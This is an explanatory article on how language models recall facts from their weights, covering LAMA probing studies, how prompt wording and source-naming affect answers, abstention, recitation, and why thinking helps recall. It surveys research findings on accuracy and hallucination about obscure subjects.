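# Recalling facts from language models: how to prompt for them, and when to trust the answer about obscure people and things

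## What it means for a language model to recall a fact

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and people routinely ask them for facts, such as when a treaty took effect, who designed a bridge or where a minor composer was born. Many chatbots can search the web for the answer. When they don't, they have to rely on what the model retained from training, which researchers call its parametric knowledge. Recalling a fact means producing it from this knowledge alone. Models usually recall facts about famous subjects correctly, but when asked about obscure people and things, they may give wrong answers that read just as smoothly.

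### How a fact gets in and comes out

Developers train language models on trillions of words of text, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024). They split the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and have the model predict each next token. The training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters), the large set of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that followed in the text more likely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's predictions are close to random early in training, but after enough sentences it is more likely to predict "right", "around" or "back".

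Models learn facts the same way. A model trained on many sentences about the Declaration of Independence will give "1776" a high probability after "was signed by the Second Continental Congress in the year". According to *Language Models* (2023), a guide for lay readers, that is the closest such a model comes to encoding a fact. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained on text with the names anonymised. On a fill-in-the-blank test of facts, a three-billion-parameter model with ordinary training scored 40.3%, while its counterpart trained on anonymised text scored 3.8%.

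To write an answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. This step is called sampling. The software then adds the token to the text and the process repeats. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers each time it is asked.

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) lists the most probable answers from BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in a blank anywhere in a sentence. The probabilities are converted here from logarithms to percentages. For "Adolphe Adam died in ___", BERT gave Paris about 61% and London 3%. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", it gave Rome and Florence about 17% each, Naples 15%, Milan 9% and Bologna 8%. Conti was born in Florence. BERT seems to recall where Adam died, but for Conti it seems to be choosing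 among Italian cities. A reader can't see this difference in the finished sentences, because each contains only one city name.

A program can check whether a database has an entry for Conti, but a language model's weights have no entries to check. OpenAI states on its help page that its models keep no copies of their training text, but this doesn't hold for all language models. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that two of Meta's Llama models had memorised most of several books, and a few from end to end. This cannot be the normal case for training text, though, because models have too little capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. If that rate holds for larger models, one with 70 billion parameters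 would store about 32 gigabytes, whereas a trillion tokens of English take up roughly four terabytes before compression. Even when a model has memorised a passage, it produces the text one predicted token at a time, with no index pointing to it.

A language model has no index of its facts, so unlike a database, it may be unable to count the people it has facts about or look up a marriage from either partner. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 million statements that researchers had drawn out of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by asking about one subject, then about every name in the reply, and so on. The statements covered about 1.2 million people, but ChatGPT gave no usable answer when asked how many people it knew. For many marriages, the statements named B as A's spouse but gave no spouse for B. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1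 for B's spouse in 100 such cases, it gave the right name 9% of the time, no answer 13% of the time, and a false answer in the rest.

Nothing in a model's weights reliably separates a remembered statement from an invented one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that training text isn't labeled true or false. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, and a model that never learned the date can still produce one. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a dissertation by one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, they got three different titles, all wrong.

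### Inventing a case and naming one

A language model runs the same process whether someone types "Invent a plausible court case about a lost suitcase" or, in a fresh conversation, "Name a real court case about a lost suitcase". The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one, and this repeats until the case has parties, a court and a year. A person would make up the first case and try to remember the second, and would know which they were doing.

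The word "real" does matter, because it changes the probabilities. Text that asks for actual cases tends to come before actual cases, so the names of existing ones become more likely. If the training text discussed a fitting case at length, that shift may be all it takes. If it did not, the likeliest continuation still looks like a case, since that is what normally follows such a request. (The instruction may even make a fabrication harder to spot, because it calls for the format of a genuine citation.)

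Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that a prompt often works by locating something the model has already learned, and that a good prompt also rules out unwanted continuations. They tested French-to-English translation with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Without changing the model, they raised one version's score on a standard 100-point scale from 18.7 to 33.3 by replacing the original prompt format with the names of the two languages and a colon.

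Translation, however, is a skill that models learn from an enormous amount of text, whereas a particular court case may appear on only three web pages. No prompt can retrieve a fact that training did not leave in the weights. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) noted that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any given fact, and that their own model produced realistic-looking answers when it was unsure. Developers now follow the initial training with further stages that, among other things, make a model more likely to answer "I don't know". These stages help, but OpenAI acknowledges that they do not eliminate false answers. It is therefore worth instructing a model to recall a fact, but its answer still needs to be judged on other grounds.

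### The working vocabulary

Roberts and colleagues borrowed the phrase "closed-book" from exams in which students must rely on what they learned beforehand.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric knowledge | What a model can state from its trained weights alone | With search off, a model gives 1776 for the Declaration of Independence |
| Closed-book question | A question the model must answer without search, tools or supplied text | "Where was Francesco Bartolomeo Conti born?", with no web access |
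| Hallucination | A false statement presented as fact | "Conti was born in Rome." |
| Abstention | Declining to answer, or saying that one does not know | "I don't know where Conti was born." |
| Precision | The share of the answers actually given that are correct | A model answers 50 questions out of 100 and gets 40 right: 80% |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers | Of 100 answers given with 70% confidence, about 70 are right |

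Statisticians also use "recall" for the share of all true items that a method finds. Coverage is the safer word for that.

Precision and abstention should be considered together, as two older OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Although o4-mini gave slightly more correct answers, its precision was 24% (24 out of 99 attempted), against 46% (22 out of 48) for the newer model. For someone who intends to use the answers, precision matters much more than the number of correct answers.

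### LAMA and the knowledge-base claim

Systematic testing of factual recall goes back to LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a test by Petroni and colleagues. They started from facts in the three-part form that databases use, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). The main set held 34,039 facts across 41 relations, all from Wikidata, Wikipedia's free companion database. For each relation in this set, they wrote one sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". Smaller sets covered births and deaths, common sense, and 305 reading-comprehension questions rewritten as sentences with gaps. Every answer was a single word. Without extra training for the task, each model ranked about 21,000 candidate words and scored when it ranked the right one first.

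The larger version of BERT scored 32.3% on the Wikidata facts. A conventional program for extracting facts from text scored only slightly more, 33.8%, even though it was given the sentences that stated the facts and generous help in matching names. On the facts about births and deaths, BERT scored 10.5% and the program 7.6%. BERT did best, at 74.5%, on relations with one answer in each direction, such as a country and its capital. Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models trained on ever more text "might become a viable alternative to traditional knowledge bases extracted from text".

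This is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The paper compared BERT with a knowledge base that software had built automatically, with two thirds of the answers missing or wrong, and nobody had tested it against one that people curate by hand. A baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the most common answers for each relation scored 22.0%. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together. But they had tried only one wording per relation, so they regarded the scores as a lower bound, and others soon looked for better wordings.

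Within months, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) objected in *E-BERT* that BERT might be inferring some answers from names. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. They therefore deleted every question whose answer appeared inside the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch, and then those where BERT associated a person's first or last name with the right language, city or country. The smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%, and the larger's from 30.6% to 23.0%. The drop is not an exact measure of guesswork, because the filter must also have removed some facts that BERT had learned, but a good part of the original score required no knowledge of the subject.

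In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a comparable test in which every possible answer to a relation was equally common, and BERT's score dropped from 30.4% to 16.5%. BERT's five most frequent answers per relation made up 52% of its predictions, though the five most common correct answers covered under 8% of the questions. Its predictions depended largely on the sentence template and only slightly on the name inserted into it.

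BERT is now outdated, but the idea of using a language model as a knowledge base has held up better than its critics of 2021 might have expected. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) extracted 38.4 million facts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for about $7,000. Human checkers found 94.5% of a sample of 200 to be true, and more than a third of the people, places and things in the collection had no entry in Wikidata. Ghosh and colleagues had estimated that 75% of the statements in the GPT-4.1 collection were true.

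The twenty-point gap between those two percentages can't all be credited to a better model, because only the newer collection attaches a description to each name, which tells a checker whether "Munich" is the city or the Spielberg film. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper, reports that an automatic judge rated 92.8% of the newer collection's facts true with the descriptions and only 80% without them. The figures for both collections also measure precision on statements that the model itself volunteered, so they may not apply when someone asks a particular question about a particular obscure person.

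### Why recall still matters when a model can search

The obvious reasons to have a model recall a fact instead of looking it up are speed and cost. Roberts and colleagues tested T5, a Google model with about 11 billion parameters, on questions that people had typed into a search engine. With some extra training on names and dates, it got 35.2% right from its weights alone, against 41.5% for the best system that looked things up. It did so without searching a large collection and reading a long document, steps that take a lot of computation. Both scores are long out of date, but recall still saves effort because each search adds waiting time and more text for the model to process. A search is usually wasted effort when the question is what a country's capital is or who wrote a famous novel.

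Search also requires a good query, and a person who half remembers an engineer who warned about a dam sometime in the 1920s doesn't have one. A model may be able to recall a candidate name, which is useful even if it is uncertain, because the person can then search for that name and confirm it or rule it out.

A model drafting a speech or summarising a career will also add details nobody asked for, such as a year, a job title or a place of birth. Neither the model nor the reader treats these details as questions, so the model doesn't search for them and they go into the finished text from recall alone.

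## Wording a prompt that asks for real facts

A poorly worded prompt can fail to retrieve a fact that the model learned. There are six common ways to ask, and a single prompt can combine several.

| Way of asking | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| Direct question | "In which city was the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti born?" |
| Unfinished sentence | "The composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in the city of" |
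| Worked examples first | "Dante: Florence. Adolphe Adam: Paris. Francesco Bartolomeo Conti:" |
| Named source | "According to Wikipedia, in which city was the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti born?" |
| Real cases only | "Name up to five real composers who were born in Florence and worked in Vienna. A shorter list is fine." |
| Permission to abstain | "In which city was the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti born? If you don't know, say so." |

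A direct question suits a chatbot, because developers train chatbots to answer questions. The question should include whatever identifies the person, such as "the composer". One plainly worded prompt in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) tells the model to answer from "factual information in your own knowledge" and to be as concise as possible.

An unfinished sentence works well as a prompt for a model that has had only its initial training, because such a model just continues text. A chatbot may comment on the fragment instead of completing it.

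Worked examples show the model what kind of answer to give. "Italy", "Tuscany" and "Florence" would all be true answers to "Where was Conti born?", but after two examples that give cities, the model is most likely to answer with a city. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) treats examples as a way to remove ambiguity from the question rather than to teach the model anything.

### The search for better prompts

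Petroni and colleagues tried only one wording per relation on LAMA. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, generated alternatives automatically. They took related pairs, such as Barack Obama and Hawaii, found Wikipedia sentences containing both, and kept the words in between ("was born in"). When the words expressing the relation weren't between the two names, as in "The capital of France is Paris", they used a program that analyses grammar to pick out the phrase. They also paraphrased prompts by machine-translating them into German and back. They then tested the candidate prompts on a separate set of facts to see which worked best.

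The best single prompt for each relation raised the smaller BERT's score from 31.1% to 34.1%, and the larger one's from 32.3% to 39.4%. A weighted combination of many prompts raised the scores further, to 39.6% and 43.9%. Some small changes in wording had large effects. For the position an athlete plays, "plays at ___ position" beat "plays in ___ position" by 23 points. For religion, "who converted to ___" beat "is affiliated with the ___ religion" by 60 points.

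Rewording a prompt can produce the right answer just by making a wrong one less likely. In one of their examples, "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT gave Intel a probability of about 35% and Microsoft, the right answer, 11%. When "created" replaced "developed", Microsoft stayed at 11% but Intel fell to 10%, which made Microsoft the more likely answer.

Later methods dropped the requirement that a prompt make sense to a person. The search in *AutoPrompt* (2020) puts a few placeholder tokens after the subject's name, then repeatedly swaps in tokens that make the correct answers more probable on up to 1,000 training facts per relation. For the genre of music that someone plays, it produced "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ___", in which only the name Hall Overton was given. These prompts raised the smaller BERT's score to 43.3%. A model converts each token into a list of numbers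 before processing it. OptiPrompt, introduced by Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, adjusts those numbers directly, so its prompts need not correspond to any words. OptiPrompt scored 48.6%.

Zhong and colleagues also explained why such scores are hard to interpret. A prompt tuned on hundreds of facts can absorb patterns in those facts, such as which answers are common. They trained a simple word-counting program on the same facts, without a language model, and it scored 24.6% on LAMA. It had learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. OptiPrompt also got some correct answers from a network with random weights, which contained no facts.

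They then divided LAMA into 10,546 easy questions and 23,493 hard ones. A question counted as easy if this program, or a partly or wholly randomised BERT, could answer it after training on the same facts. AutoPrompt beat the handwritten prompts by 27 points on the easy questions but only 2 on the hard ones, while OptiPrompt beat them by 34 and 9. Most of AutoPrompt's improvement therefore seems to have come from the tuning facts rather than BERT's memory, but OptiPrompt probably did recover some additional knowledge. Tuning could also cause errors. For the continent of Snowdon, a Welsh mountain, both methods produced "Antarctica", the most common answer for that relation.

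Few people would tune a prompt this way to ask a chatbot one question. More usefully, the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) notes that some paraphrases may work better because they resemble the training text, which is a reason to use the ordinary phrasing of a reference work.

### Naming a source

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, tested whether naming a trusted source makes a model quote from it. The sentences they added to questions were either "grounding" prompts, which asked for information from Wikipedia, or "anti-grounding" prompts, which asked for information from Reddit or GitHub or told the model to avoid Wikipedia. The models had no search tool, so any quotation had to come from their weights.

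To measure quotation, the researchers devised the QUIP-Score, short for Quoted Information Precision. It is the share of all 25-character sequences in a model's output that occur word for word in Wikipedia:

QUIP-Score = (25-character sequences found in Wikipedia) ÷ (all 25-character sequences in the output)

Twenty-five characters is about five words. Each sequence starts one character after the last, and even a difference in capitalisation or spacing prevents a match. As a check, the researchers scored Wikipedia's own pages, which got 99.9%, and random documents from a mixed collection of training text, which got 17%, so ordinary prose scores well above zero. For questions with short answers, the models gave an answer and then an explanation, and the researchers scored only the explanation.

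The table shows ChatGPT's results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. All figures are percentages.

| Sentence added | QUIP-Score, Natural Questions | Correct, Natural Questions | Correct, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 | 77.8 |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3 | 34.8 | 78.8 |
| "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." | 37.0 | 33.9 | 76.6 |
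| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8 | 27.6 | 70.1 |
| "Respond by using information from Reddit in your response." | 26.5 | 31.6 | 75.8 |
| "Respond without using any information from Wikipedia in your response." | 32.0 | 32.0 | 76.9 |

Naming Wikipedia increased quotation and naming Reddit reduced it, so the effect depended on what the sentence asked for, not just its length. Accuracy changed much less. "Answer according to Wikipedia" raised it by one or two points, and the prompt that produced the most quotation lowered the TriviaQA score slightly.

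Results for other models varied. With the prompt that worked best for quotation, text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, gave 20.6% more correct answers on Natural Questions and 5.3% more on TriviaQA than without it. On questions that call for long explanations, QUIP-Score rose by 17.6% for GPT-4 and roughly doubled for FLAN-T5 XXL, an open Google model. Small models quoted no more than before. The approach also worked with other sources. When ChatGPT answered questions about US tax cases, naming the tax code in the prompt raised its QUIP-Score from 4.4% to 13.3% and its accuracy from 52% to 55%.

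An answer that quotes more can still be false. In the table, the prompt that announced a direct quote raised the QUIP-Score on Natural Questions by one point but lowered accuracy by five. The score measures only whether short strings appear anywhere in Wikipedia. "Was an American politician" is long enough to count as a match, whoever the sentence is about, so a biography could consist almost entirely of matching phrases and still be wrong about its subject.

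Weller and colleagues found that outputs with more quotation contained fewer hallucinations. They checked 50 outputs in each quarter of the QUIP-Score's range and found hallucinations in 20% of the lowest group, 22% of the second, 12% of the third and 6% of the highest. Fame may explain part of this pattern, since a model is more likely both to quote and to be right about a well-known subject. They also describe a failure on a question about Smokey Bear, the US Forest Service mascot whose slogan is "Only you can prevent forest fires". When told to use Wikipedia, one model completed the slogan as "Only you can remember", and its explanation matched Wikipedia more closely than the one it gave without the instruction.

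Naming a source probably helps least with obscure facts. The QUIP-Score was lower when a question's subject and its answer rarely appeared together in the training text, and this link was stronger with the Wikipedia prompt than without it. A model giving a closed-book answer has not consulted Wikipedia, so the phrase "According to Wikipedia" in that answer is not a citation.

### Asking for real examples

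Some prompts ask a model to recall several examples instead of one fact. In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote a prompt that stated a problem, told the model to "recall three relevant and distinct problems" and explain their solutions, and then asked it to solve the original. With this method, which they called analogical prompting, GPT-3.5 scored 77.8% on school arithmetic, compared with 75.8% when told to think step by step. On competition mathematics, it scored 37.3%, compared with 33.9%. Three to five examples worked best, since the model relied too heavily on a single example.

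The researchers inspected the examples behind 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. In 16 of the 100 cases the examples were irrelevant, and in another 21 they were relevant but had wrong solutions. The inspection did not cover whether the model had remembered the problems or made them up, but this hardly matters for solving a new problem, since an invented problem about drawing red balls from a bag is as instructive as one from a textbook. The full prompt even suggested using different numbers and names. But an invented engineer is useless to someone looking for a real one, so the success of "recall three relevant problems" is no evidence that "recall three real engineers" will produce real people.

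The examples may not need to be relevant. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, had GPT-3.5 write different kinds of examples before solving each problem. On school arithmetic, it scored 71.5% after writing relevant problems, 75.1% after random mathematics problems and 75.3% after biology questions. Across five other reasoning tasks, relevant examples were slightly better on average, at 63.2% compared with 61.7% for biology questions.

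For mathematics, the deciding factor was whether the examples were correct. Qin and colleagues checked 50 of each kind and found correct solutions for 62% of the relevant problems and 86% of the random mathematics problems. Relevant problems tended to be harder, so the model made more mistakes in them. When the researchers replaced the answers in the relevant examples with mostly correct ones from GPT-4, the score on competition mathematics rose from 37.0% to 44.4%. Worked examples are likewise worth checking before they go into a factual prompt.

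Requests for real people probably have the same problem of difficulty. A model can answer "Name five real engineers" with the most famous ones. If the prompt asks for five who warned about a dam in the 1920s, the model can't just choose the most famous and may recall only two who fit.

This is also why long lists are likely to drift from remembered items to invented ones. If someone asks for twenty such engineers, the names most strongly linked to the request tend to come first. After the second or third, the model may have no suitable name left, but nothing in the sampling process stops the list there, and another name normally follows "4." in a list meant to reach twenty. The model then bases later entries partly on any it has invented. This explanation is an inference from how models generate text, and neither Yasunaga's nor Qin's team tested long lists of names.

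If it is right, asking for "real cases only" will help less than removing the quota. A better request is "List any real engineers you can recall who warned about a dam before it failed, with the dam and the year. One or two names is fine, and so is none." The dam and year make each entry easier to check, although a model can invent those too. It makes sense to be most suspicious of the later entries in a long list.

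### Whether wording still matters

The wording of a plain question affects current models much less than the wording of a prompt sentence affected BERT, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found 13 of them insensitive to rephrasing. Wording can still have a large effect when it changes what the model bases its answer on, or whether it answers at all.

If a prompt contains a wrong answer, its wording can affect whether the model repeats that answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports tests of 31 models on the capitals of countries, with a statement in the prompt that contradicted what the models had learned. In Pythia, a family of open research models, most sizes followed the statement almost every time under one framing of the question. Another framing, built around the words "of course", cut this to 20% or less in all but the smallest models. Changing the framing also caused large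 swings in recent models from every family, but the swings were only about 7 to 16 percentage points in the GPT-2 models from 2019.

*MemToC* (2026) asked small models the same questions in three wordings and found that wording also affected how often they kept their original answer when a tool contradicted it. The difference was 7 to 15 points within a single model. Someone who wants a model's own recollection should therefore leave their guess out of the question, since a question like "Wasn't Conti born in Rome?" gives the model an answer to agree with.

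An instruction to rely on supplied documents can keep a model from answering from memory. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) compared a strict prompt, which limited six models to the facts provided, with a permissive one. When the prompt stated that no facts were available, the models scored 0.035 under the strict version and 0.299 under the permissive one, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. The low score reflects the models following their instructions, not what they knew. Anyone who reuses a prompt written for document search should delete that restriction before asking a closed-book question.

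### Permission to say "I don't know"

A single sentence in a prompt can permit the model to abstain. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) uses "If you don't know the answer, please simply say 'I don't know'". Its prompt also includes worked examples, one of which demonstrates abstention by giving "I don't know" as the answer.

Permission to abstain may change very little by itself. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that a correct answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. If the penalty is λ and the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average. Answering therefore beats abstaining only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 99% for a penalty of 100. The models should have abstained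 far more often as the penalty rose, but they typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

The questions in that study came from arithmetic, medical and science tests, where a model can often work towards an answer, so the result may not apply to obscure facts. How often a model abstains also depends heavily on its training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rarely abstained when allowed to, even on questions it got wrong. After further training that rewarded admitting uncertainty as much as answering correctly, it abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test that includes many little-known subjects. Accuracy fell by less than 15% of its earlier level.

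Some models respond to the instruction alone. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined every question they should have declined when the prompt told them to abstain, but they also declined 10% of the questions they should have answered. However, the test included items with conflicting evidence, and a model can probably detect a conflict in the prompt more easily than a gap in its own knowledge.

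Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test to ordinary fact recall in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*. They tested five models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, under four sets of instructions that encouraged progressively more caution. Between the runs with the fewest and the most refusals, precision (the share of attempted answers that were correct) rose by an average of 49% of its mean level, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell by 80% of its mean level.

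The instructions also did little to help the models choose which questions to refuse. Pan and colleagues measured this with a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. A score of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong. On average, the index barely changed as the instructions became more cautious, although it improved noticeably for one model, Gemma-3-12B. In a wider comparison of 16 models, model family predicted the index better than size or accuracy did, and the two Claude models scored highest. Choosing a different model may therefore improve abstention more than rewording the instruction.

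The researchers computed the index by repeating each refused question and requiring an answer. The same procedure is useful in practice. A first prompt that permits "I don't know" gives fewer but more reliable answers. A second prompt can then ask for a best guess on the remaining questions, which is useful as a lead for a search but not as a fact.

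## Having the model recall related facts before it answers

To find out where Conti was born, a user can first have the model write down what it recalls about Conti, then ask for his birthplace with those notes in the context. The notes come from the same weights as the answer, but they can change it because the model predicts the answer from text that includes them.

### Reciting a passage

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind called recitation. They compared the model to a student asked for the tenth decimal of π, who has probably never read that it is 5 but can recite 3.1415926535 and count. A language model's training text likewise contains many encyclopedia passages and relatively few questions with answers, so the model may produce a whole passage more easily than an isolated fact.

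The prompt first shows the model a few questions, each paired with a passage that answers it, and the model writes a passage for the new question. A second prompt then gives the model that passage along with the question, and the model answers. The software repeats this with 20 different passages and takes the most common answer.

On Natural Questions, recitation raised the scores of four models by about three to four points each. Google's PaLM went from 25.8% to 28.7%, and OpenAI's Codex from 31.5% to 35.8%. Some of this gain may come from the voting, since the models had only one attempt when they answered directly. The comparison was fairer on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, because PaLM had 20 attempts with each method. It scored 26.5% with recitation and 23.7% when it reasoned step by step.

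Sun and colleagues also replaced the recited passages with the top result of a keyword search of Wikipedia. Codex did slightly worse with the search result (33.2%) than with its own recitations, while the weaker UL2 did slightly better (16.3% against 14.2%). Both models did much better with the passage that contained the answer than with their own recitations, with Codex scoring 49.3% and UL2 41.0%.

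Most failures came from the recitations or from the vote. On TriviaQA, UL2 answered 53% of the questions correctly. For another 21%, none of its 20 recited passages contained the answer, and for 20%, at least one attempt gave the right answer but lost the vote. In 12% of individual attempts, UL2 answered correctly even though the recited passage did not contain the answer.

### Writing a background document

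*Generate Rather Than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022) describes generate-then-read, a method that needs no worked examples. The first prompt is "Generate a background document to answer the given question", followed by the question. The second prompt tells the model to answer the question by referring to the document it generated.

The researchers tested this on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. When the model wrote one document per question, with no voting, its score rose from 20.9% to 28.0% on Natural Questions, from 57.5% to 59.0% on TriviaQA and from 18.6% to 24.6% on WebQuestions, another set of search queries. When it read a document from a Google search instead, it scored 28.8%, 58.8% and 20.4%. A 2022 model could therefore do about as well with a document it wrote as with a search result, at least on questions that many people ask.

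Having the model write more documents helped less than retrieving more, because the model tended to repeat itself. Yu and colleagues got more variety by changing the worked examples in the prompt. They trained a smaller model to read ten of the generated documents, and it scored 71.6% on TriviaQA, compared with 66.3% when it read ten Wikipedia passages. On Natural Questions it did worse with generated documents than with Wikipedia, 45.6% against 50.1%, mainly because many of those questions depend on when someone asks them. They also warned that generated documents can contain false statements and may favour common names. Both problems are likely to be worse for obscure subjects.

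Recitation still helps some recent small models. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *From Storage to Access* as a baseline for their own method. The test was not strictly closed-book, because they also gave the models up to ten loosely related facts, with the answer removed. Recitation raised Qwen3-8B's score from 50.9% to 58.5% on TriviaQA, but only from 19.6% to 21.5% on PopQA, which has more little-known subjects. Turning on the model's built-in thinking instead raised the score to 60.1% on TriviaQA and 22.3% on PopQA.

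### Why thinking helps with simple questions

Thinking is text that a model writes for itself before its final answer. It is useful in mathematics and programming, where a model can work through a problem in steps. A question such as "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame?" has no such steps, so it would seem that a model either knows the year or doesn't.

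Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Users can switch thinking on or off in all three, so the researchers could compare both modes with the same weights. They used two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified is a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and the EntityQuestions set came from four templates, such as "Who is the author of [X]?" and "Who is [X] married to?"

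They sampled 100 answers per question in each mode and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the usual estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only wrong ones. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If 5 of 100 answers are correct, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 42% and pass@100 is 100%. At high k, the measure shows whether the model can produce the correct answer at all. This is useful for research, but less useful to someone who has 100 different answers and can't tell which is right.

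Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions. The gain often grew as k increased, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled the score at some values of k. Thinking produced correct answers that the model almost never gave without it. If it had only made the model more consistent, the gain should have shrunk as k increased, because 100 attempts without thinking would have turned up the same answers.

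To compare models, the researchers combined the gains into one number:

Ω = Σ (k × relative gain in pass@k) ÷ Σ k, with k running from 1 to 100

The weighting makes gains at high k count for more. Ω was larger for the weaker models, which suggests that they had more knowledge they could not recall directly. However, a relative gain also looks larger when the starting score is low.

Breaking questions into parts doesn't seem to explain why thinking helps. About 90% of SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that thinking helped more with the rest. They had too few complex questions to rule out a difference, but the gains on simple questions still need another explanation.

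### More computation before the answer

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so one that writes 500 tokens before answering does far more computation than one that answers at once, even if those tokens are useless. To test whether this extra computation matters, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer.

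The filler raised first-try accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With real thinking, accuracy was 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller selections of the same questions, so meaningless text seems to have produced most of the first-try gain.

Another possible explanation was that the model worked better in thinking mode, perhaps because it had more training in that mode. To test this, the researchers tried a single "Let me think." with thinking mode still on. The longer filler consistently did better, so the extra length must have helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and declined from about 4,000 onwards. Filler of any length did worse than real thinking across the full range of k.

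The Pennington question is one example of the effect. The model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking, although its thinking only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 after the long filler, but answered wrongly after a single "Let me think." These results are consistent with the averages, though one question with two neighbouring years as candidates is weak evidence.

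### Related facts as a bridge

When the researchers read the model's thinking, they found that it mostly listed possible answers, described searches it would make, or recalled facts about the subject, with few logical steps. They suspected that the recalled facts made the answer easier to reach, an effect they call factual priming. The idea comes from psychology, where thinking of one concept is supposed to make related concepts easier to remember.

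To test it, they had another model extract the facts from each thinking trace. They removed facts that repeated the question and statements that revealed either the correct answer or the one the model had chosen. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the question and the remaining facts, with thinking switched off. As a control, they replaced the facts with an equally long text that repeated "There is no factual information in the context."

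The facts worked considerably better than the control text, and a short list of them recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. In another version, the list replaced the model's thinking and matched full thinking on EntityQuestions with far less text. The list could still mention the answer in another context, so the researchers repeated the test with every mention of the answer removed and found a smaller benefit.

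When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the tenth king from that list and gave the model the first nine, with thinking off. It still answered correctly, but when given the control text it named the seventh king.

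This is similar to the example of reciting π. Lists of Nepal's kings appear in reference works, so the first nine names make the tenth a likely continuation. An obscure engineer's birthplace may not be part of any such sequence, so recalling the engineer's employer or best-known dam would probably help less.
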